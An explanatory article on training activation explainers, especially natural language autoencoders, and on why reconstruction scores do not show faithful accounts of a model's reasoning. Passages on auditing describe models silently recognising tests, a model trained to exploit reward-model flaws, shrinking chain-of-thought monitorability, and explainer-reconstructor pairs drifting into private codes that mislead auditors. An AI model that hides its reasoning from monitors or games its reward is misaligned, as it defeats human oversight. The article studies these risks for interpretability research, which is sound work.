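# Training explanation models by reconstruction or on tasks: why recovering an activation does not show what a model thinks

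## Two things an explanation of an activation can be about

Explanation models, or explainers, are language models trained to describe what happens inside other language models. Interpretability researchers use them to study how a model arrives at its output. The target model, the one being studied, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. An explainer takes one activation and writes a few sentences about it. Much of the dispute about explainers is over what these sentences describe. They may describe the information in the activation or how the target model reasons with that information, and evidence for one kind of description is often not evidence for the other.

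### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

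$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel: an early layer writes something into it and a much later layer can still read it. From the last vector in the stack the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again.

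An activation is the vector of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A 20-token prompt in a 60-layer model produces 1,200 activations, each from a point partway through the computation. The numbers are unlabeled, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so nobody can look up "price" at entry 2,051. When researchers can locate a concept at all, it tends to lie along a direction in the space, which is a weighted combination of many entries.

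Most explainers started out as ordinary language models, often as copies of the target model. A language model takes one vector per token of its prompt. Researchers replace one of these vectors with the activation and surround it with an instruction to describe it. Some explainers also take a question about the activation. The explainer responds in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ask for four or five short snippets of text per activation. Their explainer isn't given the target model's prompt, but it is still a full language model that has general knowledge and can guess and calculate, which causes problems later.

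### Four claims of rising strength

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) describes a model as a pipeline from an input $x$ through a hidden representation $h$ to an output $y$. An explanation can address what information from $x$ is present in $h$, or how that information influences $y$. Splitting each of these in two gives four claims.

Take a constructed example. The target model receives the prompt "A shop sells blue pens at 4 dollars each. What do 3 pens cost?" and answers "12". An explainer reads the activation at the final question mark, in a layer somewhat past the middle. Its text might contain any of these sentences:

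| Form of the claim | In the example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions X | "The prompt gives a price of 4 dollars." | Reading the prompt |
| The activation encodes X | "The activation holds the price, 4." | Predicting the price from the activation with a probe |
| The model uses X | "The model is relying on the 4 to reach its answer." | Changing the 4 to a 5 inside the activation and watching for 15 |
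| X leads to Y by these steps | "The model adds 4 and 4 to get 8, then adds 4 to get 12." | Changing the 8 to a 9 and watching for 13 |

Claims about what the prompt mentions or what the activation encodes are content claims, which describe what information is present. A claim about the prompt belongs here because the explainer had only the activation to work from, so it is in effect a claim that the activation carried that part of the prompt. Claims about what information the model uses or what steps it takes are reasoning claims. Claims further down the table need stronger evidence, but they don't always imply the ones above them. For example, the activation may well encode 12 once the model has worked it out, even though the prompt never mentions 12.

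Anyone who has the prompt can check a claim about what it mentions. But an explainer that has decoded "shop, pens, school arithmetic" from an activation may guess "4 dollars each" correctly, so a true claim about the prompt is only weak evidence about what the activation contains.

To test encoding, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. For the pens they would run the target model on a few thousand versions of the prompt with prices from 1 to 9 dollars, record the activation at the question mark each time, and fit

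$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $g$ turns the result into a probability for each price. If the predictions hold up on prompts left out of the fitting, the price is decodable from the activation.

If the task is to predict the total instead of the price, a probe with hidden layers could succeed on an activation that holds only a 3 and a 4 by doing the multiplication itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish between what an activation encodes and what can be computed from it. They therefore recommend using simple probes and, as a control, retraining the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real one. The problem is more serious for an explainer, which has far more capacity than any ordinary probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their explainer could in principle infer things that the activation does not encode.

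Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information it finds. The activation may encode "blue" even though blue has no bearing on 12. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has causal effects.

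Claims about use therefore call for an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model while it runs and observe the effect on the output. A common form is activation patching. In the pen example, researchers would run the model on a second prompt in which a pen costs 5 dollars, copy the activation at the question mark, paste it into the same place in the first run, and let the remaining layers finish. An answer of 15 would show that this activation affects the output, but not that the price in it does, because the model may have already calculated the total by this layer, and the pasted activation would then contain the 15 itself. A finer test swaps only the part of the activation along the directions the probe uses to read the price. If the answer still changes to 15, the model was still using the price at that point. If it stays at 12, the price may be left over from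 earlier layers and no longer needed, even though the probe can still decode it.

Researchers can also erase instead of swapping. For a yes-or-no property that a probe reads along the direction $w$, they replace the activation with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which removes everything along that direction, and then measure how much worse the model does. A clear drop is evidence of use. No drop proves less than one would like, since, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another path.

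A successful swap also doesn't show how the model reaches its answer. Changing 4 to 5 gives 15 whether the model recalls 3 × 4 as a memorised fact or adds 4 + 4 + 4. Only the addition route produces an 8, the sum of the first two 4s, so researchers would look for the 8 with a probe and change it to a 9. The answer would become 13 if the model adds step by step, and stay 12 if the model doesn't use the 8 or never computed it. A real model may use neither route, or run both in parallel and combine them. Interpretability researchers describe how a model computes something as a circuit, a map of which components take part and how information flows between them.

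*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) retells a well-known real case from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin. A map of its internal features showed one for Texas becoming active before the answer, which suggested that the model used Texas to reach Austin. The researchers tested this hypothesis by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered Sacramento, which supported the hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld point out that this evidence is limited because the features belong to a substitute model, built to imitate the original with its parts visible, although the original model gave the answer Sacramento. The analysis also took a great deal of human work for one prompt,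 and an explainer is appealing because it might give the same account without that work.

"Faithful", the usual word of praise for an explanation, obscures these distinctions because papers use it in different senses, so two papers can both report on faithfulness and have measured quite different things. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output, so their definition concerns reasoning claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the word to single claims and explicitly excludes whether explanations describe the model's downstream computation.

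### Why auditors want the reasoning

Auditors examine a model for dangerous tendencies, ideally before its release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on such audits, among other things. One of the auditors' main sources is the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, and it is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, partly because models can do more without writing anything down. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for previously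 tested models was problems that take about 6 minutes. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models and some changes of architecture improve this unwritten reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

Auditors hope that activations will reveal, for instance, a suspicion that the model never states. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, explanations of its activations showed signs that it recognised it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% on real conversations.

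How alarming that is depends on which of the four claims holds. An activation may encode "this looks like a test" the way the pen prompt's activation encodes "blue", with no effect on what the model does next. Or the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test, in which case its good behaviour there is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. The percentages alone don't show which is true. Anthropic warns that invented details about the text are easy to catch by checking the text, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

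### Reward-free and task-grounded training

No one has a dataset of activations labeled with correct explanations, so researchers have trained explainers in two other ways.

In reward-free training, no task result, label or behaviour scores the explanation. The best-known method trains a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models of which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation. The closer the rebuilt activation comes to the original, the better the text counts as being. "Reward-free" is a loose name for this. The half that writes the text learns by reinforcement learning, which cannot run without a reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reconstruction error with a minus sign in front:

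$$r = -\|h - \hat{h}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. What is missing is a reward from any task. At no point does the score depend on whether a sentence about the pens is true, or on what the target model goes on to answer.

Task-grounded training scores an explanation against a known answer or against measured behaviour of the target model. The writer of the pen prompt knows what one pen costs, so they can ask the explainer for the price and mark "4 dollars" as correct. Explainers that answer such questions are called activation oracles. This question is about content, but a trainer can also carry out the swap first and then ask what the target model will answer if the price inside the activation changes to 5, with 15 as the correct reply. Li and colleagues train explainers on experiments of this sort. They replace an activation from a prompt about Paris with one from a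 prompt about Rome, and the explainer has to predict whether the output changes and to what. This training signal bears on how the target model uses the activation, but it requires running the experiments that supply the answers and covers only the kinds of experiment someone has thought to run.

Training on a task can supply evidence about reasoning if the trainer picks the right task, but reconstruction doesn't offer that choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their training "does not explicitly incentivize" interpretable or faithful explanations, and that NLAs show what an activation encodes at one point, not the algorithms a model implements. Yet many of the explanations they publish read as reports of a model planning a rhyme, suspecting that it is being tested, or working out how to mislead a grader.

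## How an explainer is trained by reconstruction alone

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into the input. Designers restrict the code so that the network has to find a compact description instead of copying everything. The code is usually another list of numbers. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers have used for years, break an activation down into a few directions from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each direction stands for. Šekrst and Geld explain that an NLA replaces the dictionary with ordinary English, so nobody has to label anything afterward.

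The idea is a few years older than the first working systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. In March 2026 Chalnev published a small working version in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and compared it to translation, where a text translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Fraser-Taliente had by then independently developed the same method as a fellow at Anthropic. The team learned of Chalnev's work while writing their own paper, which appeared in May 2026 and applied the method to much larger models.

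### From an activation to text and back

The procedure uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and only supplies activations. The other two copies, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, are trained and together form the NLA.

Researchers begin by running the target model over a large body of text and recording the residual stream at one layer, $\ell$. They rescale each activation to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size. One of these vectors might come from the question mark at the end of the pen prompt.

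Each token normally enters the stack as a vector called its embedding. In the verbalizer's prompt, the activation, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, replaces the embedding of a placeholder token. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it computes, so the text for the same activation varies between runs. For the pens, it might write "Word problem about buying stationery, with a total in dollars expected next."

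The reconstructor gets this text and nothing else. It is a copy of the target model without the layers above $\ell$, because its job is to produce a vector of the kind found at that layer. This makes it noticeably smaller. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kitft, in *NLA Models*, lists the released verbalizer for Google's Gemma-3-27B at 27 billion parameters and the reconstructor at 19 billion. A fixed prompt presents the explanation as a text to be summarized. From the vector $a$ at the prompt's last token, the reconstructor computes

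$$\hat{h} = Wa + b,$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. Šekrst and Geld give the reason for this extra step. The state of a model that has just read a description of a pen problem is not the state of a model partway through the problem itself. The two lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region into the other.

### Measuring the error

Write $V_\phi$ for the verbalizer and $R_\theta$ for the reconstructor, where $\phi$ and $\theta$ are their adjustable weights, and $z$ for an explanation. Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

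$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V_\phi(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\,\|h - R_\theta(z)\|^2\,\right].$$

The two averages run over activations and over the texts that the verbalizer might write for each one. If the rebuilt vector also has length 1, the squared error equals $2 - 2\cos\alpha_h$, where $\alpha_h$ is the angle between the original and the rebuilt vector. The reward is the negative of this error. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives its value as 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the original, and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

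A raw error is hard to judge, because activations from the same layer tend to resemble one another and a constant guess may already come close. The fraction of variance explained compares the error with that of such a guess:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation.

A small example shows the calculation. Suppose activations had two entries instead of several thousand, and the evaluation used only two of them: $(1, 0)$ from the pen question and $(0, 1)$ from a recipe. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Guessing this average every time gives a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for each. Now suppose the reconstructor reads the two explanations and returns $(0.96, 0.28)$ for the pens and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the recipe. The errors are

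$$0.04^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40,$$

which average 0.24. The FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.5 = 0.52$, so the explanations have removed 52% of the error that the constant guess leaves. The figure compares vectors, so it doesn't mean that 52% of the sentences are true, or that the text mentions 52% of what the activation holds.

FVE also depends on which constant guess is used as the baseline. The model card for *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a reimplementation for one of Google's Gemma 4 models, says that a different baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points, so figures from separate projects may not be comparable.

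### How the two halves learn

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A small change to its weights changes the rebuilt vector slightly, so the training software can compute which small changes reduce the error and make them.

This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because words are discrete. No smooth path leads from "pens" to "pencils" along which one could follow the error downhill. Chalnev tried a workaround that treats the choice of words as if it were continuous, and had not got it to work when he published. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations, the reconstructor scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares texts written for the same activation. The score of explanation $i$ becomes an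 advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover its group. Take four explanations of the pen activation with errors of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The average is 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in the worst text, raises the probability of those in the best, and leaves the other two alone. Comparing within a group matters because some activations are much easier to rebuild than others, and a mediocre text about an easy one shouldn't count as a success.

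The advantage applies to a whole explanation. If the best explanation contains a false sentence about pencils, training reinforces that sentence as much as the rest, and only repeated comparison with explanations that lack it could eliminate it.

Both updates use the same batch of activations and texts. During the verbalizer's update the reconstructor is simply a fixed scorer, and during its own update it learns to decode whatever the verbalizer has just written. The pair can therefore drift together towards wording that works for them and for no human reader. To hold the verbalizer back, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from its reward:

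$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V_\phi \,\|\, V_{\text{init}}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of $V_{\text{init}}$, the verbalizer before reinforcement learning. If $V_{\text{init}}$ gives a word a probability of 5% and the current verbalizer gives it 50%, choosing that word adds $\ln(0.5/0.05) \approx 2.3$ to the measured divergence. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

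They also use the logarithm of the error in the reward, so that halving a small error raises the reward as much as halving a large one. They introduced this because Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces enormous activations, but they now rescale all activations to length 1, which removes the original reason. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on one type of evaluation were slightly lower, but the explanations were substantially better written at the same FVE.

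### The warm start

An unmodified copy of the target model makes a poor verbalizer. It was never trained on late-layer activations in place of token embeddings, so it responds to them with nonsense. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started reinforcement learning from such copies. Training was unstable, and in some runs the text degenerated into garble while the FVE went up, because the reconstructor had learned to decode the garble. This is direct evidence that optimizing the reconstruction score does not by itself produce readable English, let alone a true account of the model.

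The remedy was a warm start, in which both halves first learn from example explanations. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote these examples. It received passages of text that break off at some point, with instructions to list the four or five most important features a language model would use to predict what comes next. It was to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends.

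The teacher is given the text but not the activation, and it guesses how another model might be processing that text. One passage, from an article about a political purge in Korea in 1519, ends partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". The teacher wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, that the chronicle was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that quoted dialogue was likely to follow. These are sensible guesses about how the passage might continue, but the procedure doesn't check whether the target model had represented any of them at that token.

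Supervised training on these pairs then teaches the verbalizer to write the teacher's text from the activation at the end of the passage, and teaches the reconstructor to produce that activation from the teacher's text. This alone usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The teacher's instructions also fix how explanations sound. They list sample features, many phrased as expectations, such as a third list item that is "now required", and they tell the teacher to end with a feature about the final token and what it implies. Explanations from the finished NLA follow the same pattern. In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 is about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The last paragraph of the explanation describes the final token and what it "sets up", and several of the suggested endings mention rabbits. Reconstruction training may well account for the rabbits,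 since naming the right animal should help to rebuild the activation. But the phrasing, in which a model is always expecting something, came from the teacher. An explanation that reads like a report of a plan is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it appears, because the verbalizer would use much the same phrasing for an activation with no plan in it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Their main precaution was to use mostly web-like text instead of conversations. Unlike a chat, a chronicle or a recipe has no assistant whose motives the teacher might speculate about.

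Chalnev warmed up his explainer differently, on about 50,000 examples that mixed questions about a model's behaviour with exercises in predicting the tokens around an activation. None of the examples came from a teacher imagining a model's thoughts. After reinforcement learning, the explainer mostly guessed at the surrounding text. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev suspects that the later training reinforces whatever habit the warm-up instils, whether that is describing or guessing the text. This is a conjecture, but the results of both projects are consistent with it.

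### Choices in the recipe

Bazzani and Mossing later published a complete recipe for a small open model in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Comparing it with the two original systems shows how much designers must decide for themselves.

| | Chalnev | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Bazzani and Mossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Qwen3-8B | Three Claude models and several open ones | Qwen3-8B |
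| Layer | 18, the middle | About two-thirds of the way up | 24, two-thirds of the way up |
| Source of the warm start | Questions and token prediction | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Limit on the explanation | 128 tokens | Under 500 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Reward | Cosine similarity | Minus the logarithm of the error | Minus the squared error |
| KL penalty measured from | The original language model | The warm-started verbalizer | The run's starting checkpoint |

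A standard NLA reads one layer, so it misses anything the model represents only at other layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. An NLA reading a layer just below the middle produced explanations that mentioned reward models. One reading a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits of the model but not the idea behind them. Bazzani and Mossing avoided having to choose one layer for the verbalizer by giving it 28 vectors at once, one from each of layers 8 to 35. This version did about as well as the single-layer version or better on their tests. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, since rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit.

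The injection scale $\alpha$ sets how large the activation is when it enters the verbalizer. What the early layers add would soon swamp a small vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large one passes through these layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights are adapted to such vectors. To choose $\alpha$, they train verbalizers on correct and on shuffled explanations and look for the scale at which the correct ones help most. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is far longer than a typical token embedding. Results depend noticeably on $\alpha$, and the researchers weakly recommend learning the scaling instead.

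The reconstructor is nearly the same model as the target, so it could easily recover the activation if the verbalizer copied out the whole source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by keeping explanations under 500 tokens and training on activations from longer passages. The verbalizer can still copy part of the text, which can be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A short limit gives some protection against long quotations, but it also leaves less room for subtle content.

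**Data mix.** For the Claude models, about 95% of the training text was web-like and the rest came from conversations of earlier Claude models. For the open models, half the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chats, which suits auditors, who mostly study assistants. Gaps in the mix carry over to the explainer. Chalnev trained his first version on English only and tested whether a reader of its descriptions could identify the language of a text. Accuracy was close to chance, at 51% to 55%. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised it to 79% to 86%.

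A high $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, keeps the text fluent but ties it to the teacher's guesses, while a low one gives the verbalizer more freedom to find useful wording, including private code. Bazzani and Mossing set it to 0.01. The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. Chalnev measures the divergence from the original language model, which favours ordinary English of any kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure it from the warm-started verbalizer, which favours the teacher's style in particular. Even so, the writing in their explanations gets steadily worse during training.

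### Results and cost

The Claude NLAs had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, on Hugging Face, reports a similar rise, from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps.

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The model card for the released verbalizer, kitft's *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, lists an FVE of 0.763, but this was measured on training data. The processor-hours don't include the warm start, which also requires the teacher to write examples. Bazzani and Mossing used activations from five positions in each of 100,000 documents, or half a million in total.

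Researchers don't have to train a new NLA for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train an NLA on an early snapshot of a Claude model, and it appears to keep working on models related to that snapshot. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* likewise finds little loss of FVE when an NLA is applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on.

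Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard a transcript of that length as roughly the practical limit. Transcripts in real audits are often longer, so auditors have to choose which passages to read.

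## Why a good reconstruction does not fix what is said about reasoning

A good reconstruction does not show that an NLA's text describes the model's reasoning. One might argue that it does, in three steps. The reconstructor can rebuild most of the activation from the text, so the text must contain most of what the activation contains. The activation contains the model's reasoning at that point. Therefore the text describes the reasoning. Each step has a gap, and the gaps have separate causes, so closing one leaves the others open.

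### Copying the prompt

Only two things determine an activation: the target model's weights and the text up to that position. In symbols,

$$h = f_M(x_{\le t}),$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to token $t$ and $f_M$ stands for the first $\ell$ layers of the target model. The reconstructor starts with those same layers, so an explanation that repeated the prompt word for word would give it everything needed for a perfect reconstruction. For the pen prompt, the ideal explanation by this standard is "A shop sells blue pens at 4 dollars each. What do 3 pens cost?" It contains no information about whether the model multiplies or adds.

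Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that a monitor who knew the weights could compute every activation from the transcript, and so would learn nothing new from the activations. The reconstructor is close to that position, but an auditor with the same transcript can't run billions of weights in their head. The auditor wants to know what the model does with the transcript, which the reconstructor can compute without being told. An explanation that lets the reconstructor recover the activation may therefore leave out what the auditor is looking for.

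Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this failure input inversion, and their 500-token limit on explanations guards against it. They suggest that in an explanation that short, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the input does.

The limit doesn't prevent an explanation from copying a short prompt, though. The pen prompt has about 20 tokens, so an explanation could fit many copies of it. With longer texts, an explanation can still copy parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find sentences from the source text quoted in their explanations. These quotes don't dominate, but they expect that more optimization could make the problem worse.

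Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence on whether describing the processing is the better use of scarce tokens. They gave their target model problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and had it answer immediately with a number. They applied the NLA to the last token before the answer, and a judge model checked whether the explanation named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Averaged over 12 training runs, such mentions became more common during the first 100 steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that naming the method contributes too little to the reconstruction, so more useful content displaces it. This is a conjecture, and a plausible technique may not be the one the model used. But if describing the processing were the better use of tokens, mentions of methods should have held steady or increased.

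### A false statement can score as well as a true one

Copying is a problem of omission. The loss also tolerates statements that are wrong, and a toy case shows how far this goes.

Suppose one feature of the activation is $+a$ when the model suspects a test and $-a$ when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The verbalizer outputs either "suspects a test" or "does not suspect a test", and it is right with probability $q$ in each case. We ignore the rest of the activation.

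The reconstructor reads the sentence and has to pick a number. Under squared error, the best choice is the average of the values that accompany that sentence. When the text is "suspects a test", the true value is $+a$ in a fraction $q$ of cases and $-a$ in the rest, so the best guess is

$$\hat{x} = qa - (1-q)a = (2q-1)a.$$

The expected error is the average squared value minus the square of this guess:

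$$a^2 - (2q-1)^2a^2 = 4q(1-q)\,a^2.$$

The other sentence gives the same result with the signs reversed. If $a^2$ is 1% of the total variance of the activations, the sentence adds $(2q-1)^2$ percentage points to the FVE.

| How often the statement is true | Best guess on reading "suspects a test" | Expected error | Contribution to FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $-0.8a$ | $0.36a^2$ | 0.64 points |
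| 50% | $0$ | $a^2$ | 0 |
| 60% | $0.2a$ | $0.96a^2$ | 0.04 points |
| 90% | $0.8a$ | $0.36a^2$ | 0.64 points |
| 100% | $a$ | $0$ | 1 point |

A verbalizer that is right 90% of the time gets the same reconstruction score as one that is wrong 90% of the time, because the reconstructor learns to interpret the second verbalizer's statements as their opposites. A human reader who takes those statements literally will be misled 90% of the time.

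When the sentence is right only 50% of the time, it carries no information. The reconstructor ignores it and guesses 0, and the error is $a^2$ whether the sentence is true, false or missing. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 60% increases the FVE by only 0.04 percentage points, for example from 70.00% to 70.04%. Someone looking at the FVE would not notice that an NLA had become better than chance on the one question an auditor cares about.

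The toy case leaves out that real NLAs rescale their vectors to length 1, but this makes little difference. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the lowest possible error is then

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that receive the explanation $z$. In the toy case the length of this average depends on $q$ only through $(2q-1)^2$, so 90% and 10% still score alike. The formula has another awkward consequence, which is that text can narrow down the possible activations without moving their average, and then it earns nothing.

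One of their examples is much like the coin flip. The source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation correctly conveys that the text gives someone's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. If the verbalizer rarely gets such names right, the reconstructor can learn to treat any of them as "some name", and the invented names then barely increase the reconstruction error.

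Denamganaï proves that the symmetry between true and false wording is not limited to yes-or-no statements. Take any rule $\sigma$ that replaces each possible text with a different one, and never gives two texts the same replacement. Let the verbalizer apply the rule after writing, and let the reconstructor undo it before reading. The two changes cancel:

$$(R_\theta \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V_\phi) = R_\theta \circ V_\phi.$$

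The rule might swap "suspects a test" with "trusts the user" throughout. The rebuilt activation would still be the same, and so would every score that depends only on it. So no FVE, however high, can guarantee that the words have their normal meanings. The proof concerns only what is possible. Denamganaï notes that better reconstruction and more truthful text may still go together among the NLAs that training actually produces. But private codes do occur in practice, at least in the small synthetic settings of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

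Claims about reasoning raise a further difficulty, which Šekrst and Geld illustrate with an invented explanation. It claims first that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may already be enough for the reconstructor to locate the region of activation space. If the second adds nothing to that, the score would stay the same if it were deleted or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second claim does change the rebuilt vector, its effect on the score depends on that change, not on whether the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld present the first possibility as a limiting case, and experiments would have to show how often real explanations come close to it.

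An explanation can also be true and still leave out the reasoning. In the Dallas example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the concept of Texas would score them equally. Šekrst and Geld admit this is an idealization, because a real activation at that point carries much more than Texas and the two phrases wouldn't rebuild it identically. Still, any difference in score would depend on how closely each reconstruction matched the activation, so either phrase might score higher.

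### Large parts of an activation may matter little

Suppose the explanation is worded honestly and the only problem is an imperfect reconstruction. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Whether this error affects the model's behaviour depends on its direction and on what the later layers do with it, but squared error measures only its length.

The relation between the two can be worked out for small errors. Let the rebuilt activation be $h + \delta$. The remaining layers turn an activation into one score for each possible next token, called a logit, and the probability of token $i$ is

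$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},$$

where $u$ is the list of logits. If someone replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one, the logits change by approximately $\Delta = J\delta$. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation.

The KL divergence, which the previous section used to compare two verbalizers, can also compare the model's predictions before and after. Write $A(u) = \ln \sum_j e^{u_j}$, so that $\ln p_i = u_i - A(u)$. Then

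$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i\,(\ln p_i - \ln p'_i) = A(u+\Delta) - A(u) - \sum_i p_i\Delta_i.$$

For small changes, $A(u+\Delta) - A(u)$ starts with the term $\sum_i p_i\Delta_i$, which cancels against the last one. It had to cancel: as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so it has no slope there. What remains is the second-order term,

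$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\Big[\sum_i p_i\Delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\Delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\Delta.$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prediction stays as it was. Substituting $\Delta = J\delta$ gives

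$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

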